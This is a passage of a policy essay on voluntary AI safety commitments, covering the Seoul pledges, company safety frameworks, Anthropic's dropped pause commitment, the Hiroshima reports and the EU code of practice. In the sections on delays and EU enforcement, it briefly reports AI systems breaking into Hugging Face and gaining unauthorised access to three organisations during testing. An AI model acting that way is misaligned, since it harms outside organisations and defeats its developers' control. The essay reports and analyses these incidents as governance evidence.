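- Mistral AI, from France
- Inflection AI, from the United States
- the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of every framework and found only twelve developers that had published one by September 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had no framework as of June, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Of the nine companies that missed the deadline, therefore, only Nvidia seems to have caught up in the following eighteen months.

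None of the three Chinese signatories has kept the promise, while twelve of the other seventeen have. Zhang and colleagues note that Chinese regulators mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security, and haven't required anything like a framework for catastrophic risks. A Chinese developer may therefore see little benefit at home in writing one. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute similarly complained that Z.ai leaves the most serious risks entirely to the government.

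In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework that other Chinese developers could adopt, with "red lines" that a model must not cross, so the lack of an example to copy doesn't explain why some have not published their own. Chinese companies have also been slow to publish test results. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published any evaluation of risks. But five of the eight companies that fell short of their Seoul commitments were not Chinese, and four of those five (Inflection, IBM, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute) come from countries where another company did publish a framework.

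### Google's model card and xAI's missed date

Two disputes in 2025 show how much the wording of a promise matters. On March 25 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card. Developers use model cards to report what a model can do, where it fails and how they tested it. Google had signed the White House pledge, which called for public reports on significant new models, and the Seoul pledge, which called for openness about how companies were managing risk.

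Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental, had already tested the model for safety, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the public started using the model, and critics complained that it gave little detail about dangerous capabilities.

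In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

Google's defence is weak in substance. A report is meant to tell people about a model they can use, and the public could use this one whatever Google called it. But the defence is hard to refute on wording, because the White House pledge didn't say whether an experimental version counted as a release or how soon a report had to follow. Google had scored 86% on public reporting in Wang and colleagues' study, which covered the period up to three months before the release. That score shows that a good record on a promise doesn't guarantee a company will keep it for the next model.

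xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left itself less room for argument. It published a draft framework on February 10, 2025, during the Paris summit, and said it would release a revised version within three months. May 10 came and went without any comment from the company on its official channels. In July it launched a new flagship model, Grok 4, with the framework still unfinished. The final version is dated August 20, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

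xAI missed its own deadline by more than three months. It eventually delivered a fuller framework, and the complaints may have helped, but by then it had other reasons to finish. The EU had published its code of practice in July, and the Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks from xAI and four other developers to approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States.

xAI has since fallen short on another part of the Seoul pledge, which lets a company change its approach if it publicly explains why. Zhu found that xAI had revised its framework four times by June 2026, counting a small change to the first draft, without publishing an account of any of the revisions. The other six companies with more than one version on record had all published some account of what they changed.

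### Which promises companies kept

Companies were more likely to keep a promise, or at least to be seen keeping it, if it required them to publish something. In Wang and colleagues' study, public reporting scored 64%, while the promise to protect model weights, which required no document, came last. Of the Seoul signatories, 60% have published a framework. Part of this pattern must arise because outsiders can see a published report but not how well a server is guarded, so companies may be keeping some promises that look broken.

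Setting a deadline also seems to help, although the evidence comes from a single case. None of the White House promises had one. Companies that signed at Seoul rushed to publish in time for the summit, and few others did so afterward. That suggests a deadline has most of its effect before it passes, while governments and journalists are paying attention, and that a second deadline might have led some of the remaining companies to publish.

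Broken promises were easier to identify when the promises were specific. xAI had named a document and a date, whereas Google could argue about what counted as a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that vague commitments in the frameworks themselves also make it difficult to tell whether a company has kept them.

The evidence that precision makes companies behave better is weaker. The promise to research societal risks is among the vaguest in the White House text, yet it scored 55%, partly because many activities counted toward it. One of its questions was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. This became much harder to satisfy once the researchers required proof that a team had adequate resources or real authority, and only Google and Inflection passed. The request for a programme to detect insider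 threats is fairly specific, yet almost no company could document one.

Cost and self-interest probably explain much of the variation in compliance that the pledge's wording doesn't. Every company described its models' capabilities, because doing so advertises them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested a model for every danger the pledge named, from biological weapons to self-copying.

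The same difference appears inside the Seoul frameworks. The most demanding parts of the pledge were thresholds for intolerable risk and a commitment to pause. Twelve of the twenty signatories had produced frameworks by December 2025, when METR compared them. Nine of the twelve had thresholds based on a model's capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six clearly contained all three, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment two months after the comparison.

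It is harder still to establish whether companies do what their frameworks require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outsiders had rarely assessed this, because most frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and no standard external audit exists.

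## Whether companies copied stronger safeguards or weaker ones

A company can keep every promise in its safety framework and still become less careful, because it can rewrite the framework. Scoring companies against their own documents misses this. To see whether competition has strengthened or weakened their safeguards, we have to track how the documents change over time and what each company copied from the others.

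### How far the frameworks spread

In summer 2022, Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude and decided not to release it, partly to avoid setting off a race. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Holding back the model gave rivals a chance to get ahead without setting an example for them to follow.

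The written policy of September 2023 had more influence. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind and others followed. The number of companies with such policies reached twelve by the end of 2025 but hadn't risen by September 2026, so the spread seems to have stopped.

Publishing a framework is the easiest part to copy. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the contents of all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a score, a supporting quotation and a suggested improvement on every criterion. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

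Low scores against aviation and nuclear standards aren't surprising in an industry this young, so comparing the companies with each other is more useful. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it matched the highest score any company got on each criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 54%, three times the median, and every measure needed to reach it was already in at least one developer's framework.

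| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, who checks) | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |

If companies quickly copied each other's best practices, the median score would be close to the ceiling. Some gap would exist even with a good deal of copying, because the ceiling combines the strongest parts of twelve documents. A single snapshot also can't show whether the gap is shrinking. But Anthropic, the top scorer, was 20 points below the ceiling, so it had plenty to copy from companies that scored worse overall.

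The gap is widest in governance, where copying ought to be easiest. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet. Anthropic promised in its first policy to appoint an executive responsible for risk, a post that costs little compared with a training run. About two years later, it was still the only company to describe such a post in detail. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere mentioned something similar, and the other eight companies scored zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on involving internal auditors.

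That is fairly strong evidence against quick copying, because the practice was public, cheap and well known. It isn't conclusive, because Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, and a company may have a risk officer its framework doesn't mention. Still, companies seem to have copied the idea of having a framework much more readily than the parts that would let somebody inside the company say no.

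### Ways out that depend on rivals

The frameworks also came to include competitor-contingent clauses, which make a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the history of Anthropic's clause. In the 2023 policy, it was a footnote saying that Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

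In the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic made the exception much wider by no longer requiring an emergency. If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would also make the case to the US government for regulation.

OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements. To do so, it must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm, and still be more protective than the other developer.

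Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, and the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too. The most serious threshold in Meta's February 2025 framework also depends on rivals, though less obviously. A model reaches it if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. Once a competitor has released a model with the same abilities, Meta's model is no longer unique, so a dangerous release by another company can make a similar release by Meta acceptable.

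Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken collectively. A developer may be right that its own release adds little to the existing danger. But if every developer reasons this way, each release raises the level of danger against which the next company measures itself.

Anthropic was also the first to adopt the broad exception, about six months before OpenAI. If the order in which the frameworks appeared is evidence of a race to the top, then by the same reasoning the exceptions may have spread from company to company too.

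Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lists many smaller changes in its changelog. In October 2024 the company raised the maximum time between full evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had forced teams to test often at the expense of testing well. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On May 14, 2025, it stopped requiring its level 3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, and it activated level 3 later that month.

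The company gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. Stelling and colleagues found that other companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and noted that without a changelog, outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from backsliding. Even with a changelog, many reasonable exceptions can add up to a much weaker policy. The insider change is the most concerning because it narrowed a standard just before the company had to meet it.

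### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic had called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 of the policy, dated February 24, 2026, removed that language. Anthropic now commits only to the measures it will take regardless of what other companies do, and lists separately the measures it thinks the whole industry should take.

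Its main reason was a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

This is the assurance game described earlier, with a developer that has lost confidence in its rivals. The policy acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up its commitment because it expected others to be careless, before a pause had harmed it. Most developers think they are more responsible than the rest, so they can use the same argument.

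Williams and Freund report another reason, which I find stronger. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. A company may be more honest about a model's dangers if calling it dangerous doesn't force a pause.

Anthropic kept all its existing protections, including the level 3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but weakened its commitments about future safeguards. It turned its commitment to security strong enough to keep state hackers from stealing model weights into a recommendation for the industry. It dropped its promise to make an affirmative case for safety once models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. It also removed, without explanation, radiological and nuclear risks as categories and references to cyber operations.

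In return, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Every three to six months, a Risk Report assesses the overall danger of the company's models, including some used only internally, and explains why it decided to go ahead. The roadmap sets public goals that the company grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They argue that Anthropic had three choices: keep the pause commitment and actually pause, keep it and invoke the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because they think a company should be honest about promises it won't keep, and they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. But they worry that a report admitting unacceptable risk won't cause the alarm that a pause would have, and that the company still assesses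 itself. They also say that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz considers the change a matter of trust. He says Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". He writes that many people now expect the company to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business. He asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

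Anthropic probably did not break its promise as worded, because the exception had existed from the beginning. But Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct people who understood it that way. Anthropic benefited because candidates, customers and lawmakers thought the commitment was stronger than it was, and the recruitment effects that Amodei describes depend on that kind of trust.

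### Matching up and matching down

Suppose we could rate safeguards from 1 to 5, and one company is at level 3 and its rival at level 5. If the weaker company has a clause requiring it to match a stronger rival, both end at 5. If the stronger company has a clause allowing it to drop to a weaker rival's level, and uses it, both end at 3.

If both clauses are in force, the result depends on which company moves first, and weakening safeguards is usually faster than strengthening them. A company can switch off a filter in a day but may need months to build one. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival would keep its safeguards from falling below 4. A promise to match stronger safeguards helps only if the weaker company makes it, and weaker companies have the least reason to do so.

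Anthropic moved from one kind of clause to the other. According to Williams and Freund, its old policy started from a high level of protection, which the company could lower if rivals were lax. The new one starts from a lower level, which the company raises if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The starting point makes no difference when a company knows exactly what its rivals do. Under either policy, it would match a rival whose protection level is 5 or 3, assuming it uses the old policy's exception to go down to 3.

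But companies often don't know how strong a rival's safeguards are. Suppose Anthropic can determine a rival's level only half the time and otherwise keeps its starting level. The table shows Anthropic's average level under each policy.

| Rival's real level | Start at 5, may go down to match | Start at 3, must go up to match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |

Starting high gives one more level of protection in both cases. If two companies start at 3 and each waits for proof that the other's safeguards are stronger before raising its own, both will stay at 3. If they start at 5 and each waits for proof that the other's are weaker before lowering its own, both will stay at 5. The reply on Anthropic's behalf is that its old level 5 existed only on paper, because the company could not have built those safeguards alone. If so, the right comparison is between two companies that are both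 at 3, one of which has promised more.

Anthropic's upward clauses are in Appendix A of version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. All but the last depend on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that can fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is well ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
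| Its competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, delaying as necessary |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it cuts risk significantly more and that Anthropic could match it at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

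Anthropic has a duty to delay only if every rival can make a strong case for safety. If Anthropic is at 3 and has one rival at 5 and another at 1, it has no such duty, because the rival at 1 can't make that case. Anthropic might still have to try to copy the safeguards of the rival at 5, but only if copying them would cost it no more than they cost that rival.

No clause covers the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case, a statement it clarified in April 2026. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether any of the three situations applies. Williams and Freund nonetheless welcome the clause about better safeguards as support for a race to the top, and hope other companies will adopt it. The clause works without anybody's agreement,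 and it could apply more often as companies publish more about their methods.

### Four weaker pause commitments

In March 2026, Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 AI Safety Index found that four leading companies had weakened their pause commitments.

The index covers much more than the frameworks. A panel of outside experts reviews evidence about each company and gives it letter grades. Stelling and colleagues describe an earlier edition as having 33 indicators in six areas, which makes it broader than their own study but less detailed on any one document. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a C+. Because the grades rest on expert judgement, small differences between companies mean little, whereas anyone can check a change in the wording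 of a pause commitment.

The four companies that moved in the same direction may have copied one another, or they may have responded to the same competitive pressure, as the prisoner's dilemma predicts. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had made their safeguards depend on rivals well before February 2026, so Anthropic's revision can't have started the trend. The difference matters for policy. If companies copied Anthropic, a leader that restored its commitment might lead others to restore theirs, but if they were all responding to the same competition, its example would do little.

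### Anthropic meets its own threshold

Nine months after giving up its pause commitment, Anthropic said it had crossed the kind of line the commitment was meant for, a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, probably because of automation. If the effective computing power behind its models normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled rate.

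Anthropic had revised this definition in July to capture the beginning of a runaway acceleration. The change made the threshold harder to reach, because a steady rate of progress would no longer count, even if it would have slowed without AI tools.

In early November, the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing said the company might "imminently" reach the threshold. The amended version of November 10 said the company had reached it, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Yet the system card for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, said the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the amended prospectus is about where the company's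 research is going.

This was candid of Anthropic. Its policy allowed it to rely on expectations, but it could have avoided the declaration by pointing to its current models and waiting. The declaration supports the argument that Anthropic would report danger more readily once doing so no longer forced a pause. Misleading investors in a prospectus also carries legal risk, so the company had a reason for candour unrelated to its safety policy.

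The declaration required fairly little of Anthropic. For this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development, systematic checks on how its models behave, better attacks on its own safeguards and reports open to outside review. It recommends that the industry go further and protect model weights against the most capable states, but it doesn't promise to do so itself. The policy didn't require it to stop. Its promise to delay when it is well ahead would apply only with clear evidence that no competitor was close, and Amodei has written that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

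### A delay that no pledge required

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow down anyway. It had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. After training any model that advanced the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. It had also held back the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause on all such releases, whereas Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the pause covers some frontier models and will last until the company gets better at detecting and preventing misuse.

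The halt had wide exceptions. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Safety work was exempt from the 14-day wait. Anthropic also kept selling its current products, two of which it had released only three weeks earlier. Fable 5.2 went on general release, while Mythos 5.2 went only to vetted organisations, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported.

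Amodei said no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The company was using the time to move engineers from building capabilities to security, alignment and monitoring. Dozens had already moved and more than 100 others were moving. It was also training sensitive models on isolated computers, to make their weights harder to steal, and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei argued that six weeks is a substantial concession when American companies are so close together and at most six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

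The 14-day wait is meant to keep a new model from immediately improving its successor, and that one the next, without people understanding what is happening. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), he believes even 14 days is enough to break the tightest version of this loop and give researchers time to study a model before it helps build another.

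Outsiders can't check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay by a software developer, observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts. The company also decides which research counts as safety work. Anthropic had already told investors in its October 26 filing that it had recently put off pretraining by more than a month, so it made the decision before it declared the threshold met. The essay accepts that the company did move something, since lying in a prospectus is legally risky.

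Anthropic's conduct doesn't fit either theory of pledges well. The company promised to pause, then withdrew the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October filing as showing that it would let independent evaluators in but would not otherwise slow the frontier alone. A month later, it announced a modest slowdown that no pledge required. Pessimists who expected competition to rule out restraint by a single company were wrong, at least about this six-week delay. But the episode gives little support to the view that written commitments produce restraint, since the company delayed training under a weaker policy than the one it had dropped.

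Investors didn't punish the announcement, and Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it was made. The rise isn't good evidence that investors rewarded caution, because funds that follow the MSCI stock indexes had to buy the shares that same day. Some of the public was hostile. InfoQ quotes one user who replied to Amodei that they hoped Google would crush both Anthropic and OpenAI, and another who told OpenAI that its safety measures were excessive.

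OpenAI responded within hours. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They pointed to OpenAI's own pause in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, which it said seriously hurt its competitive position. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* notes that OpenAI's pause followed a series of security breaches by its systems, while Anthropic's followed no such breaches. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, almost a month before Anthropic disclosed its delay to investors.

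OpenAI paused first, because of its own accidents. On November 30 it defended its record by citing that pause, and it didn't announce a new one to match Anthropic's. No rival is reported to have adopted the 14-day wait or the hold on releases by December 5. Five days is too short to conclude much, since OpenAI took three months to publish a framework after Anthropic's first policy.

The same essay contains a better example of possible upward copying. Amodei notes in a footnote that since summer 2026 OpenAI has assessed the risks of training and using models internally. Anthropic began covering internal models in its Risk Reports that February, and in March Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier developer explained its decisions about such models in a structured way. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's example, but it also had a strong reason of its own, because in July it disclosed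 that one of its systems had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

Amodei no longer relies only on setting an example. In the essay announcing the delay, he wrote that voluntary steps by individual companies are not enough and that only a law can ensure that all of them comply.

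## What regional and thematic coalitions have achieved

Companies and governments can act in groups without a law that binds every developer, and since 2023 they have formed enough coalitions to compare. If small coalitions work as their supporters hope, their commitments should grow stricter, outsiders should copy them, and members should carry them out. Almost every coalition has published a text, but there is much less evidence of what its members did afterwards.

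### The Hiroshima reports

The G7's Hiroshima code lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, but for more than a year companies had no system for reporting what they had done about them. The OECD opened one in February 2025, with 39 questions that organisations in eligible countries could answer publicly.

Twenty-four organisations had reported under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) code of conduct by late November 2025. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed all the reports, surveyed 110 people in the field and interviewed some of those involved. Nine of the organisations were Japanese, seven American, two Canadian and two German, with one each from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. None came from Britain, France or Italy, though their governments had helped to write the code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all reported,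 as did telephone companies, consultancies and three firms with fewer than ten employees.

The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described policies for the whole company, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models, which makes the reports hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues found most answers high-level and difficult to verify. Companies seldom distinguished safeguards they already used from ones they were planning, and they described red-teaming without giving error rates or other results. Some frontier developers gave less detail than they could have and relied on links to documents they had already published. *OECD Report Finds Growing Transparency Efforts Among Leading AI Developers* (Irfan, 2025) reports that the OECD's own analysis found few companies beyond some large ones using watermarks or similar marks of origin.

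Nobody checks whether the answers in Hiroshima reports are true. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that staff confirm that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but don't assess the substance. Organisations that report then appear under a Hiroshima brand, which lacks what club theory calls "swords", meaning monitoring and enforcement. Customers therefore can't use the brand to tell careful companies from careless ones. When researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed ranking or scoring the reports, participants objected. The White House accord of September 2026 has stricter checks, since its signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

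Salesforce, which reported in the first round, argues that the framework can make transparency a competitive advantage (OECD, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*). Bogen and colleagues found a more modest benefit, that writing a report can help staff clarify who is responsible for what and notice gaps. This might well make a small firm more careful, but not because of pressure from rivals.

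The OECD launched a second version in May 2026, with simpler questions meant to attract smaller firms. OECD (2026) lists 55 organisations that pledged in advance to use it. Anthropic, Google and NTT, which all reported in 2025, are not on the list, though they may have reported anyway. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September, according to its *Inside AI risk management*, so at most 56% of the listed organisations had reported by then. The OECD had asked for reports by September 1 to include them in its next analysis, but in November it gave the cutoff as January 15, 2027.

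That is still more than the 25 reports published in 2025, and the new format makes the answers easier to count. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Twenty of those described specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight said they assessed the whole system, including the model and the tools and data an agent can reach. These are the organisations' own accounts, but a later round could show whether the numbers rise.

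The Hiroshima code hasn't become stricter. Its eleven actions are the same as in 2023, and the OECD has made reporting on them easier. Support has widened slightly, with 57 countries in the Friends Group by January 2026.

### Europe's code and the law behind it

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but the duties behind it are mandatory. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the few developers with the most advanced models. About 26 companies signed when the code opened for signature in the summer of 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 signatories, plus xAI for one chapter. All the companies Euronews named remain on the list, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft,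 OpenAI and Mistral, so the departures seem to be smaller organisations. No large Chinese developer has signed.

On July 18, 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright rules as overreach.

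The link to law changes a company's reasons for signing. Under a pure pledge, a company that stays out avoids the cost of the precaution. Under the EU code, it still has to meet the legal duty and only chooses how to prove that it has. Let *m* be the cost of following the code and *a* the cost of proving compliance some other way. Let *x* be the amount by which signing lowers the chance of a fine, and *T* the size of the fine. Signing pays when

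*m* < *a* + *xT*.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €200 billion, the maximum would be €6 billion, so lowering the chance of that fine by one percentage point would be worth €60 million. A regulator probably wouldn't impose the maximum straight away, so the real benefit is likely to be smaller. But signing could still pay off financially even if customers didn't care whether a company signed.

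The Commission has encouraged this view by promising signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. According to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025), the Commission had announced stricter controls for companies that did not sign. Meta evidently thought the code went so far beyond the law that *m* was higher than everything on the other side. A company with a large legal department can make that choice more easily, because *a* is relatively low for it.

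For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules. It gained that power on August 2, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI set out how its practices matched the code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. This resembles the rush to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, but companies now faced a regulator as well as bad publicity.

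The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some requests to developers covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

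OpenAI and Anthropic both received information requests from the EU AI Office, although both had signed the code. The requests concerned summer incidents in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents, and the Commission hasn't announced that either company broke the rules.

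This is the clearest case so far of someone with legal powers following up on what signatories do. That work depends on a small staff, with 34 people in the office's regulation and compliance team and 38 in its safety team, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The code's text has not changed since July 2025, but breaking a promise in it has become riskier because the same conduct may break the law.

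The Commission has since used the same approach for AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations have signed a second code on marking and labelling such content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The longer list of signatories doesn't necessarily mean this code is more attractive, since the labelling duties apply to many more companies than the few that build general-purpose models.

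### Regional bodies and the "third path"

Most governments belong to neither the G7 nor the EU. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) examines what some of the others have done through four forums. It draws on 327 documents and press releases on AI from 2015 to 2024: 99 from the African Union, 85 from ASEAN, 72 from APEC (the Pacific Rim) and 71 from the G20. A language model did the first coding, and the researchers checked quotations by hand, developed the themes themselves and mapped the connections between them.

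Turobov and colleagues found that all four forums they studied emphasised the same ten themes, including education, work, gender equality, climate and the digital economy. They argue that the forums' members are rejecting the choice between American, Chinese and European models and taking a cooperative "third path". In their view, different rules can serve the same purpose. To reduce bias, for example, APEC favours supervised trials of new technology, ASEAN favours fairness checks, and the African Union favours data that represent Africans properly.

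This is good evidence that governments with very different interests can agree on which subjects matter, but weak evidence that they treat AI more carefully as a result. Turobov and colleagues write that the accountability outcomes converge, but they studied texts and did not measure whether, for example, a bank's lending model in Jakarta or Nairobi became less biased. They describe ASEAN as mandating fairness safeguards, though its 2024 guide on AI governance and ethics is voluntary. Safety is not one of the ten themes. APEC and the G20, which both include the United States and China, produced 143 of the documents, or 44%, so the two rivals help write some of the texts that make up the "third path".

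They also argue that these forums enforce their policies by building capacity, meaning that members help one another comply instead of punishing failure. This may well work for a ministry that wants to supervise AI but has no trained staff, though it won't influence a company that has plenty of expertise and would rather not comply.

ASEAN added a supplement on generative AI to its guide in 2025, but the guide is still not binding. In 2023, Reuters reported that EU officials had been urging Asian governments to follow Europe's stricter approach, and that ASEAN's draft was friendlier to business. The toughest step in the region came from a single member, Vietnam, whose parliament passed an AI law in December 2025. The African Union adopted its continental strategy in 2024, with a plan that runs to 2030, so it is early to judge results.

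The G20's 2019 AI principles do not legally bind companies, as Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*. Even a binding treaty may have little effect for years. Golpayegani and colleagues report that 18 countries and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but none had ratified it as of March 2026.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits brought in more governments as they went on, but their promises became less demanding after the second.

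| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Major AI powers that didn't | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | Identify the risks of frontier AI together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Develop shared thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | United States, Britain | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
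| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | None | Spread the benefits of AI |

Ministers at Seoul meant to have proposals for thresholds ready by the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none. The two governments that refused to sign it gave different reasons. Britain's stated objections were that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and didn't deal sufficiently with national security. JD Vance, the American vice president, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

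Some commitments produced results. Governments at Bletchley backed a shared scientific assessment, which became the International AI Safety Report. Most companies that signed the Seoul pledge kept it at least to the extent of publishing a safety framework, and the pledge had more visible effects than anything ministers signed there.

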